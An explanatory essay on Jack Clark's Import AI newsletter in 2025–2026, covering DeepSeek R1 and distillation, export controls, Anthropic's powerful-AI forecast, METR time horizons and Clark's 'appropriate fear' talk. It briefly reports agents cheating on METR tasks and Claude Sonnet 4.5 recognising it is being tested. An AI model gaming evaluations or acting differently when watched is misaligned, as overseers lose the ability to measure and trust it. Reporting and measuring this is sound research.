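# Import AI in 2025: DeepSeek R1, the forecast of powerful AI, and the dispute over "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear"

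## The newsletter in 2025 and its reading of DeepSeek R1

Import AI is a newsletter about AI research, written by Jack Clark. Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2021 he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models, and in 2025 he was its head of policy. A typical issue summarises a few recent papers, and most summaries end with a paragraph headed "Why this matters". Some issues add an essay, and most finish with a very short piece of science fiction.

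Clark has an obvious conflict of interest, because he selects and interprets research on competitors' systems, and some of that research bears on laws and export rules that Anthropic lobbies on. In *Import AI 397* (January 2025), for instance, an essay on how well Claude answers him appeared a few items before his assessment of a Chinese competitor. The conflict is a reason to check his summaries against the papers, though it does not make them wrong.

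A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers, and the written steps are its chain of thought. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for outcomes instead of showing it the right output. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

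### R1 and Clark's summary of it

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. On 27 January Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies train on, lost about 17% of its market value, and DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store that week, as NBC DFW reported. Issue 397 of Import AI also came out on 27 January. In it, Clark thought people were missing that DeepSeek had shown how to turn other companies' models into reasoning models, and he wrote little about prices or markets.

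R1's training began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model of 671 billion parameters (37 billion of them active at any one time) that the company had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first applied reinforcement learning to it directly, with no worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked every answer, against the known result in mathematics or by running tests on code, and gave it a reward $r_i$. Training then pushed the model towards answers that beat the average of their group of $G$, by the measure

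$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns one point. The right ones then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew much longer, though no one had asked for that.

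The team called this model R1-Zero. It reasoned well but its output was hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so they used it as a source of training data. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote its correct solutions to a few thousand problems as readable first-person reasoning, and the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the result, training it further to imitate those examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, they drew several answers per problem from this model and kept the correct and legible ones. This gave them about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which they added about 200,000 samples of ordinary writing, translation and factual questions. To produce R1, they went back to the original DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned it on all 800,000 samples, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

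Clark's summary has the order right from the worked examples to the fine-tuning on 800,000 samples. It leaves out R1-Zero and the last round of reinforcement learning. The last round matters little for his purposes, since it mostly improved general instruction-following and moved the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. R1-Zero matters more. It supplied the worked examples, and it took 101,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours that Guo and colleagues reported for the whole project. A reader of issue 397 could easily think that a small set of good examples had been lying around to begin with. (Clark's heading also speaks of 800,000 "tokens". The samples average more than 5,000 tokens each, so the true figure is about 4.3 billion.)

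Clark could not have known the chip-hours, which come from the revised paper that Nature published in September 2025 after peer review. That paper put the cost of R1 at $294,000. Elizabeth Gibney reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that the base model had already cost roughly $6 million. These figures support Clark's remark that none of it was very complicated, provided, as he said, that one has a good model to start with.

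### The proliferation argument

Clark cared about the part of the paper that describes work done after R1 was finished. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on the 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME. When the team instead trained a Qwen model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0%. So for a small model, copying a strong reasoner works better than learning to reason from scratch, and it takes far less computing power.

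Clark concluded from this that a government could not control AI by watching only chips and electricity, which are bulky and come from few suppliers, because a file of 800,000 samples is easy to copy and hard to trace. Control would also have to extend to the websites through which companies serve their reasoning models, to keep chains of thought from leaking out. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, but R1's weights were now public, and Clark argued that anyone could run R1 and make as many samples as they liked. He called the release a "one-way ratchet" for AI capabilities worldwide, and in his headline he declared that proliferation, the spread of capabilities beyond the control of their developers and of governments, was guaranteed.

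Clark wrote that "all these forms of control have become moot", which could refer only to hiding chains of thought or also to controlling chips. His premises support only the narrower claim, because the recipe always needs a strong base model, and somebody has to pay for the chips that train it.

Copying also has limits. The distilled Qwen model scored below its teacher's 79.8%, and imitation alone offers no obvious way to surpass the teacher, though Guo and colleagues expected that adding reinforcement learning would help considerably. R1's release guaranteed that reasoning near R1's level would stay available to anyone with the hardware to run it. That level will keep rising only if developers keep releasing stronger models or samples keep leaking from closed ones.

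### Two early tests

Two weeks later, Clark, in *Import AI 399* (10 February 2025), reported two projects that bore on the prediction.

One was SYNTHETIC-1, from Prime Intellect, a startup that pools computers from around the world. Clark wrote that the startup had "proved this out" by releasing 1.4 million reasoning examples made with R1. This was premature. *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025) had announced 1.4 million tasks with programs for checking the answers, and had invited people to contribute computing power so that R1 could produce the solutions. On 20 February, Prime Intellect published two million solutions in *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025). It selected about 900,000 that had passed the checks and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model largely outperformed a comparable one trained on 114,000 samples, though it lagged on competition problems in Python.

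Clark's description came true within a fortnight, and the mechanism worked as he had said it would. To generate the samples, contributors ran R1 on machines with eight high-end Nvidia H200 chips each, supplying 6 × 10²² operations in total. A hobbyist could not afford that much computing, but it is a modest amount for a company. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training DeepSeek-V3-Base had taken about fifty times as much. Pooling hardware also worked that summer for a further four million samples, when Prime Intellect counted more than 1,250 chips, including consumer graphics cards, joining in three days (*SYNTHETIC-2 Release*, 2025).

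The other project, s1, is more striking but fits the argument less well. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to produce a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They removed faulty items and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long chains of thought. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. When the fine-tuned model was answering questions, they extended its chain of thought by suppressing the marker that ends it and adding the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set were correct, so the model seems to have learned a way of working more than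 particular knowledge.

The table compares s1 with the DeepSeek models, using scores from Guo et al. and Muennighoff et al. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Training for reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
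| s1-32B | 1,000 samples from Gemini | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | about 800,000 samples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | the full procedure, 671 billion parameters | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The two teams tested under different settings, and the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so only the large gaps in scores are informative.

s1's samples owed nothing to R1. They came out of a closed model, through Google's own interface, and Clark reported as much. This means that s1 is no evidence for the claim in his earlier headline, that R1's release made the difference. It does support another part of his argument, that a company gives away something valuable whenever it shows its model's chains of thought. The quantity that has to leak also turned out to be much smaller than 800,000 samples, though the team did draw 59,000 from Gemini in order to find its 1,000.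 Google could have shut this route by hiding the chains, as OpenAI had. R1 is the reason that shutting it would not have helped for long. In a later version, s1.1, the team replaced the Gemini chains with ones from R1, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), and Muennighoff and colleagues call that version the better one.

s1 also fell well short of R1, as Clark acknowledged. It solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems, where R1 solves about 24. Eight hundred times as much data closes around two thirds of that gap at the same model size, but on GPQA the distilled model remains nine points behind R1. A plausible reason is that broad scientific knowledge sits in the larger base model and does not travel with the chains of thought. Cheap copying had spread competent reasoners, then, and the 1,000-sample result is poor evidence that it could spread the best ones.

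### Whether chips still decide who leads

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Clark's company, Anthropic, gave the fullest statement of the opposing view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days after issue 397. He argued that R1 had not changed the need for chips. In his account, reasoning training was so new that nobody had yet spent much on it, and raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still produced huge gains. At such a "crossover point", several companies with good base models could make a good reasoning model. He expected this to end once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reasoning training.

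Amodei also found DeepSeek's costs unsurprising. He guessed that the price of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 an expected point on the curve. It performed close to American models seven to ten months older and cost much less. Companies put such savings into better models, so demand for chips keeps growing. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that a smuggler can hide a billion dollars of trade but hardly a hundred billion, so well-enforced export controls would determine whether China had such systems too.

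DeepSeek's researchers lend this some support. In early experiments, Guo and colleagues got no meaningful gains from reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and they concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model. They wrote that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Chips also matter after training. If one copy of R1 occupies a server with eight high-end chips, someone with a hundred times as many chips can run roughly a hundred times as many copies, even though anyone can download the model for free.

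*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary the Brookings Institution published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argued instead that the controls may be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to get more out of limited computing power. Amodei thought DeepSeek had too many chips for scarcity to be the explanation, and cited reports that it owned 50,000. R1 is a poor test of the stricter controls that came later, because DeepSeek trained it on 512 H800s, a chip that American rules allowed into China until October 2023.

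Anthropic's March 2025 request to the White House for tighter chip controls is mostly consistent with the earlier claim by Clark, its head of policy, that control had become moot. Export controls limit who can train the next model and how many copies anyone can run, while Clark's argument concerns imitation of existing models. A government can reasonably try to slow its rivals' training while conceding that it cannot stop the copying.

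Amodei's case depends on an American lead lasting long enough to become a durable advantage. But distillation shortens leads, because a laboratory short of chips can gain some of the capability a rival used its chips to develop by collecting the rival's outputs. In a footnote, Amodei took no position on reports of distillation from Western models, so his essay leaves out the mechanism that Clark had just called the biggest thing people were missing. If Clark was right, chip controls had to be paired with a policy on access to the outputs of closed models.

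### The prediction in late 2026

Open-weight models have spread much as Clark expected. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a joint investigation by two US House committees found Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb's customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Both companies said that they had no contract with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. As the committees pointed out, spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely the models are used. It is hard for a government to control a model when it cannot see where the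 model is being used.

How far the open-weight models trail the best closed ones is harder to pin down. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their main evidence is a September 2026 statement by an unnamed American developer that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete software exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. A five-month gap in one field does not establish the lag in general. Both sources also have an interest in the claim, since the developer competes with Zhipu and the committees want Chinese models out of federal contract work. Even so, if the comparison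 is roughly right, it is the best confirmation that issue 397 has had, because within half a year of Anthropic withholding an ability on safety grounds, anyone could download something close to it and remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it. This seems to count against the view that chips are decisive. The committees also describe Chinese open-weight models as competitive with leading American systems, which is hard to reconcile with that view because Amodei had expected the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models to end rapidly.

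The House Homeland Security Committee's explanation is distillation. It wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American frontier models. Clark repeated similar suspicions about R1 in issue 399. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, told Gibney that he could not be completely sure, but that replications elsewhere suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without such examples.

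If the findings about the later models are correct, Clark was right about the mechanism but wrong to conclude that R1's release had made it pointless to guard the outputs of closed models. Developers who wanted to keep up with the frontier in 2026 still set up false accounts to get those outputs, presumably because training on R1's chains of thought could not give their models the abilities that newer models had learned.

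Further releases are not guaranteed either. Newer Chinese licences require some big companies to negotiate their own agreements with the developer, and the House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered keeping the best models from users abroad. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but new releases depend partly on decisions the Chinese government has yet to make.

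## Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027: the forecast and the evidence from agents

R1 persuaded Clark that AI abilities would spread. Five weeks later his company told the American government how strong it expected those abilities to become, and when. On 6 March 2025, in reply to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined such systems by four properties:

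- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering
- the ability to use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet
- the ability to reason through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would
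- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

### How firm the date was

Anthropic attached no probability to this forecast, and its documents differ on how sure it was. In the web post announcing the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited the date to an essay by its chief executive. But in that essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) had written only that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took this as an admission that he had no clear timeline. The post thus presented the earliest plausible date as the expected one. The post was closer to Amodei's view by January 2025, when he called 2026 or 2027 most likely in his essay on DeepSeek.

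The submission kept the cautious "could" for 2026 and 2027, but also said powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A reader could therefore take it as a firm forecast of powerful AI by January 2029 or a tentative one for 2027.

Clark said that he and Anthropic would be more forthright in 2025 about the speed of AI progress. In an interview with Politico, he said "we have this notion" of powerful AI systems being built in late 2026 or early 2027. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted both remarks on his blog, wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from companies that are raising money and lobbying, but that he takes Clark more seriously because of Clark's newsletter.

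By January 2026 the forecast date had become less definite again. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

Clark expected much slower economic growth than the forecast might suggest. On 28 March 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how fast the US economy would be growing in ten years. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), Clark answered 3% a year in his bear case and 5% in his bull case. Cowen put the current average at 2.2% and said he often heard forecasts of 20% or 30%. Clark's estimates were lower because he thought AI would transform a small part of the economy quickly, while large parts such as healthcare would adopt it slowly. He also thought AI researchers always underestimate the physical world. He said he would not buy a robot butler that held his baby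 correctly 60% of the time, which was the best success rate in a paper on robot hands he had just read.

The two forecasts are compatible if powerful AI can exist for years before hospitals and factories change much. Clark added that he had consistently underestimated AI progress and might be doing so again.

### The dilemma in issue 405

On 24 March 2025, Clark wrote in *Import AI 405* that everything he had advocated so far was a "no regret" action, useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2040. His examples were independent testing of AI models, government monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at AI companies. He wrote that these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027.

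He also gave three alternatives that people would regret if the date was wrong. AI companies could adopt extreme security to protect their models from theft, but this would make staff miserable and slow research, so companies might later abandon it. Governments could require third parties to test models before release, which would add friction to development and risk a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. Or people like Clark could dramatise specific misuses to get policymakers' attention. The publicity could give someone the idea, and if the misuses didn't happen, policymakers would trust the next warning less.

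The two groups are less distinct than he made them seem. Anthropic had just asked the government for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, because it projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by then. A country that built all this capacity would have good reason to regret it if powerful AI did not arrive until 2040.

Some critics read the essay as Anthropic, a company founded on fear of a race, now arguing against regulation because it might slow progress. Others replied that Clark was asking whether he should take measures with serious drawbacks more seriously. The text supports the second reading, since he calls the measures with few drawbacks inadequate. But the critics were right that he didn't commit himself to any of the measures with serious drawbacks. He ended by asking for a larger conversation. Anthropic had taken a similar position on testing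 in its submission. It wanted the government to first build the capacity to gather evidence of critical national security risks, and to require testing if there was such evidence.

### The METR time horizon

The same issue contained the best evidence for a short timeline. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, had measured AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, and the agent is usually several times faster.

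METR had people and agents attempt three sets of tasks: 66 single steps of a minute or less, 97 software tasks of up to about eight hours, and seven research engineering tasks of eight hours each. (Clark gave the total as roughly 150, but these add up to 170.) The best model, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an estimated success rate of 50% on tasks of about one hour and 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results, this means that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The odds are 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, 1 to 1 at one hour, and 1 to 8, or about 11%, at eight hours.

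The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR thought there was a high chance that agents would reach tasks of a working month, or 167 hours, by 2030. From one hour, that takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{1}\right) \approx 7.4 \text{ doublings}$$

At seven months per doubling, agents would reach week-long autonomous work in 52 months, around the middle of 2029. Progress may have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every four months, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that rate, agents would get there in 30 months, in the second half of 2027. Anthropic's date for week-long autonomous work therefore required progress at least as fast as the 2024 trend.

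The table starts both trends at one hour in February 2025 and compares them with METR's results for three later Claude models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took those results from METR's data file in October 2026. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 7-month doubling predicts | 4-month doubling predicts | Measured at 50% | Measured at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 1 h | about 1 h | 15 min |
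| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 h | 4.8 h | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.3 h | 8 h | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 4 h | 11.3 h | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h |

The slower trend no longer fits, since even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is twice what it predicts. METR's current fit for models since 2023 has the time horizon doubling every 129 days. At that rate, it would grow from 17.4 hours in April 2026 to a working month in about June 2027. Not every developer kept up, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had a measured time horizon of only 5.7 hours.

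METR can't measure the trend much further. In May 2026, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. Cheating also complicates measurement. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 with those runs left out, and more than 270 with them counted as successes. METR endorsed none of these estimates. Extrapolating the 129-day trend gives about 65 hours for December 2026.

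### From tasks to jobs

Clark thought that long horizons would matter enormously. Most tasks take no more than tens of hours, he wrote, and people break up the longer ones, such as writing novels and whole programs, into pieces. If that is right, an agent with a horizon of a month could do almost any task.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the step. The people it timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire about two hours, and an employee who knows the project might need far less time. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also cleaner than real work, with a specification and an automatic check. Agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected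 to people sharing the chart online as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

Clark reported evidence of the gap in issue 405 of his own newsletter. Google DeepMind had tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, based on 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The model solved 12 of them, including 4 of the 28 medium ones but none of the 12 hard ones. Clark concluded that fully automated attacks were far away but that models could already help attackers. About a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

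Agents also struggled with ordinary office software. In *Import AI 413*, Clark described OSUniverse, a test by the startup Kentauros AI whose tasks range from reading the date on the desktop to solving a jigsaw puzzle on a web page. OpenAI's computer-using agent scored 47.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28.4%. The designers had set the difficulty so that no agent would exceed 50%, so the scores mean little without a human comparison. The designers say an average office worker can do every task perfectly.

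Despite good results on benchmarks, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% between February and June 2025, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). A follow-up study gave unreliable data because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, and METR (2026) concluded that the new data understated the benefit. It thought AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026. The 20% slowdown is therefore good evidence only about early 2025.

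### Greenblatt's case against the forecast

Ryan Greenblatt made the most careful criticism in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He thought that powerful AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years and that society was badly underprepared for it. But he gave it only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

He first had to make the forecast testable. He argued that powerful AI, as Anthropic described it, should be able to fully or almost fully automate AI research, do most remote scientific research at any given company, and do the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. The forecast would be wrong if AI was obviously capable of none of these by the start of July 2027.

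He then worked backwards. For powerful AI to exist in March 2027, AI would have to succeed more often than not at a day's engineering work inside an AI company by March 2026, and at two weeks' work by June. By December it would have to automate research engineering altogether. The trend he took from METR's data pointed to much less by the end of 2026, a time horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours at 80%. He answered likely objections by arguing that AI could speed up engineers considerably before it changed the pace of AI progress, and that breakthroughs big enough to break a trend come about once a decade.

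Mythos Preview reached both of Greenblatt's trend figures in April 2026, eight months early. It also roughly met his aggressive schedule. He proposed halving a METR horizon to estimate the length of real engineering tasks an AI can do inside a company, and half of Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours is about one working day. The schedule's June step would have needed a METR horizon of around 160 hours. The three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of that figure, so METR's data don't show whether AI stayed on schedule. Greenblatt's 6% was reasonable given the trend he had, but progress was faster than that trend.

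The probability also bears on the choice in issue 405. Suppose a costly measure brings a benefit $B$ if powerful AI is near and a cost $C$ if it is not. With probability $p$ that it is near, the measure is worth taking when

$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. At that probability, the benefit only has to exceed the downside, but at 6% it has to be nearly 16 times as large. Even that is not an absurd requirement for mandatory testing, which might prevent a catastrophe, but it is much harder to meet for a security regime that everyone at the company hates.

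### How much of AI research AI does

Automating AI research is the clearest of Greenblatt's tests, and it bears on Clark's later argument that AI is beginning to design its successors. The share of code that AI writes is a bad measure of that automation. Greenblatt pointed out that when Claude was probably writing most of Anthropic's code in 2025, staff said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by the company's own models. A month later Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

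Both can be true, because AI can do more of the work without the work being finished sooner. In his analysis of Anthropic's code output, Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where everything besides coding is a strict bottleneck. If that other work took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double total output. DeepMind's position has also shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

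Only Anthropic has had an outside check. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

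Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI dramatically accelerates progress, which the company defines as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Greenblatt had expected AI to have little effect on the pace of progress until much later, and this part of his case has proved least accurate. Still, improving models twice as fast with people supervising is some way short of improving them without people.

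### The four properties in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the public evidence does not show a system with all four properties. The forecast has not failed, because its deadline is early 2027 in Anthropic's web post and the end of 2027 in its submission.

AI comes closest to the Nobel standard in mathematics. The LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Few of these were easy. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. However, Anthropic had predicted this level in most disciplines, and the count doesn't measure progress in others, such as biology. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a proof needs no laboratory.

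Agents have become much better at digital work since OSUniverse, though they remain unreliable. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The index is a harder test than the property in the submission, which only requires being able to use the interfaces, because it also measures the quality of the finished work. It is a fair test of the stricter definition in Amodei's essay, which requires more skill than the most capable humans have. Fable 5.2 fails that test on most projects.

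Whether the evidence supports the forecast for autonomous work depends on which part of "hours, days, or even weeks" is the standard. METR's data show that agents can complete software tasks with clear goals that take hours, and make it plausible that they can complete ones that take days. Tasks that take weeks would require a longer time horizon than METR can yet measure, and the longest it has measured at 80% success is still about three hours.

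The evidence is weakest for control of physical equipment, as Clark's remarks to Cowen suggested it would be. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a language model, but it was achieved in a simulation and is about the success rate at which Clark said he would send the butler back. Running laboratory equipment through software may well be easier than moving a body.

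## Clark's case in "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear"

Seven months after Anthropic's forecast, Clark discussed how people should feel about powerful AI in the closing talk at The Curve, a conference that the Golden Gate Institute for AI ran in Berkeley from 3 to 5 October 2025. He published the text on 13 October in *Import AI 431* (2025). According to the institute's *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), the 350 attendees included AI researchers, the president of the American Federation of Teachers and an editor from Steve Bannon's *War Room*.

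Clark's audience differed on politics more than on how much AI matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Bending the Curve* (2025), described a board where dozens of them had used pins to mark how important they thought AI would be. Most put it level with the rise of the human species. The only pin as low as electricity or the internet was an example placed by the board's maker. Clark hardly needed to convince this audience that AI was a big deal, and in much of the talk he asks them to tell everyone else.

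Clark used "technology optimist" to mean someone who thinks that people can build artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, and that it might come soon. A pessimist thinks it is impossible. This optimism is mostly a belief about how fast AI will progress, so someone who expects AI to end in disaster could share it. Clark also hoped that people would manage to align such systems, or make them act as people intend, but said that success was not certain.

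The fear is of what he called a creature. He remembered being a child who saw shapes in a dark bedroom, turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and the creatures are real, while some people spend enormous sums to persuade us that they are only clothes. Underneath the imagery is an argument with five premises:

- More computing power and data have kept producing new abilities, and nothing technical seems to stand in the way of more.
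- Developers grow these systems instead of designing them, and do not fully understand what they get.
- The bigger the systems become, the more they seem aware of what they are.
- Their goals come apart from what people want.
- They have begun to help build their successors.

Clark used history to support his claim about computing power. In 2012 a team won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by using more data and computing power than anyone before. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player after playing the equivalent of thousands of years of games. His third example was OpenAI's first GPT models, which he watched his colleagues build. He also noted that the leading laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year and would spend hundreds of billions the next. This spending shows that the laboratories believe the prediction but doesn't prove it right,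 though the time horizons and mathematical results of 2026 tend to support it.

### What the 12% measures

Clark's evidence for growing awareness was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released two weeks before the essay. He said its signs of situational awareness had jumped and it sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. Online, he summed up the essay in two graphs, one of which put the model's situational awareness at 12%. Mowshowitz, who reproduced Clark's posts in *AI #138 Part 2*, thought the number was far too low.

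The 12% most likely comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 4.1, play out more than 600 scenarios with Sonnet 4.5, posing as users or giving it tasks to do with tools. A second copy of Opus 4.1 scored each transcript from 0 to 100% for speculation by Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test. Anthropic averaged the scores after filtering out the most obviously fake messages. The scores were about 25% higher without the filter, which would raise 12% to 15%.

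The 12% average is better explained by the model openly calling out about one test in eight than by faint suspicion in all of them, because Anthropic also reported that about 13% of transcripts contained a refusal or a remark about being tested. In scenarios run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 brought up being evaluated 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit, counted unambiguous references in 58% of cases, against 22% for Opus 4.1. No single figure is the true rate, because it depends so much on how artificial the scenarios are, but all three testers found a sharp increase over earlier models.

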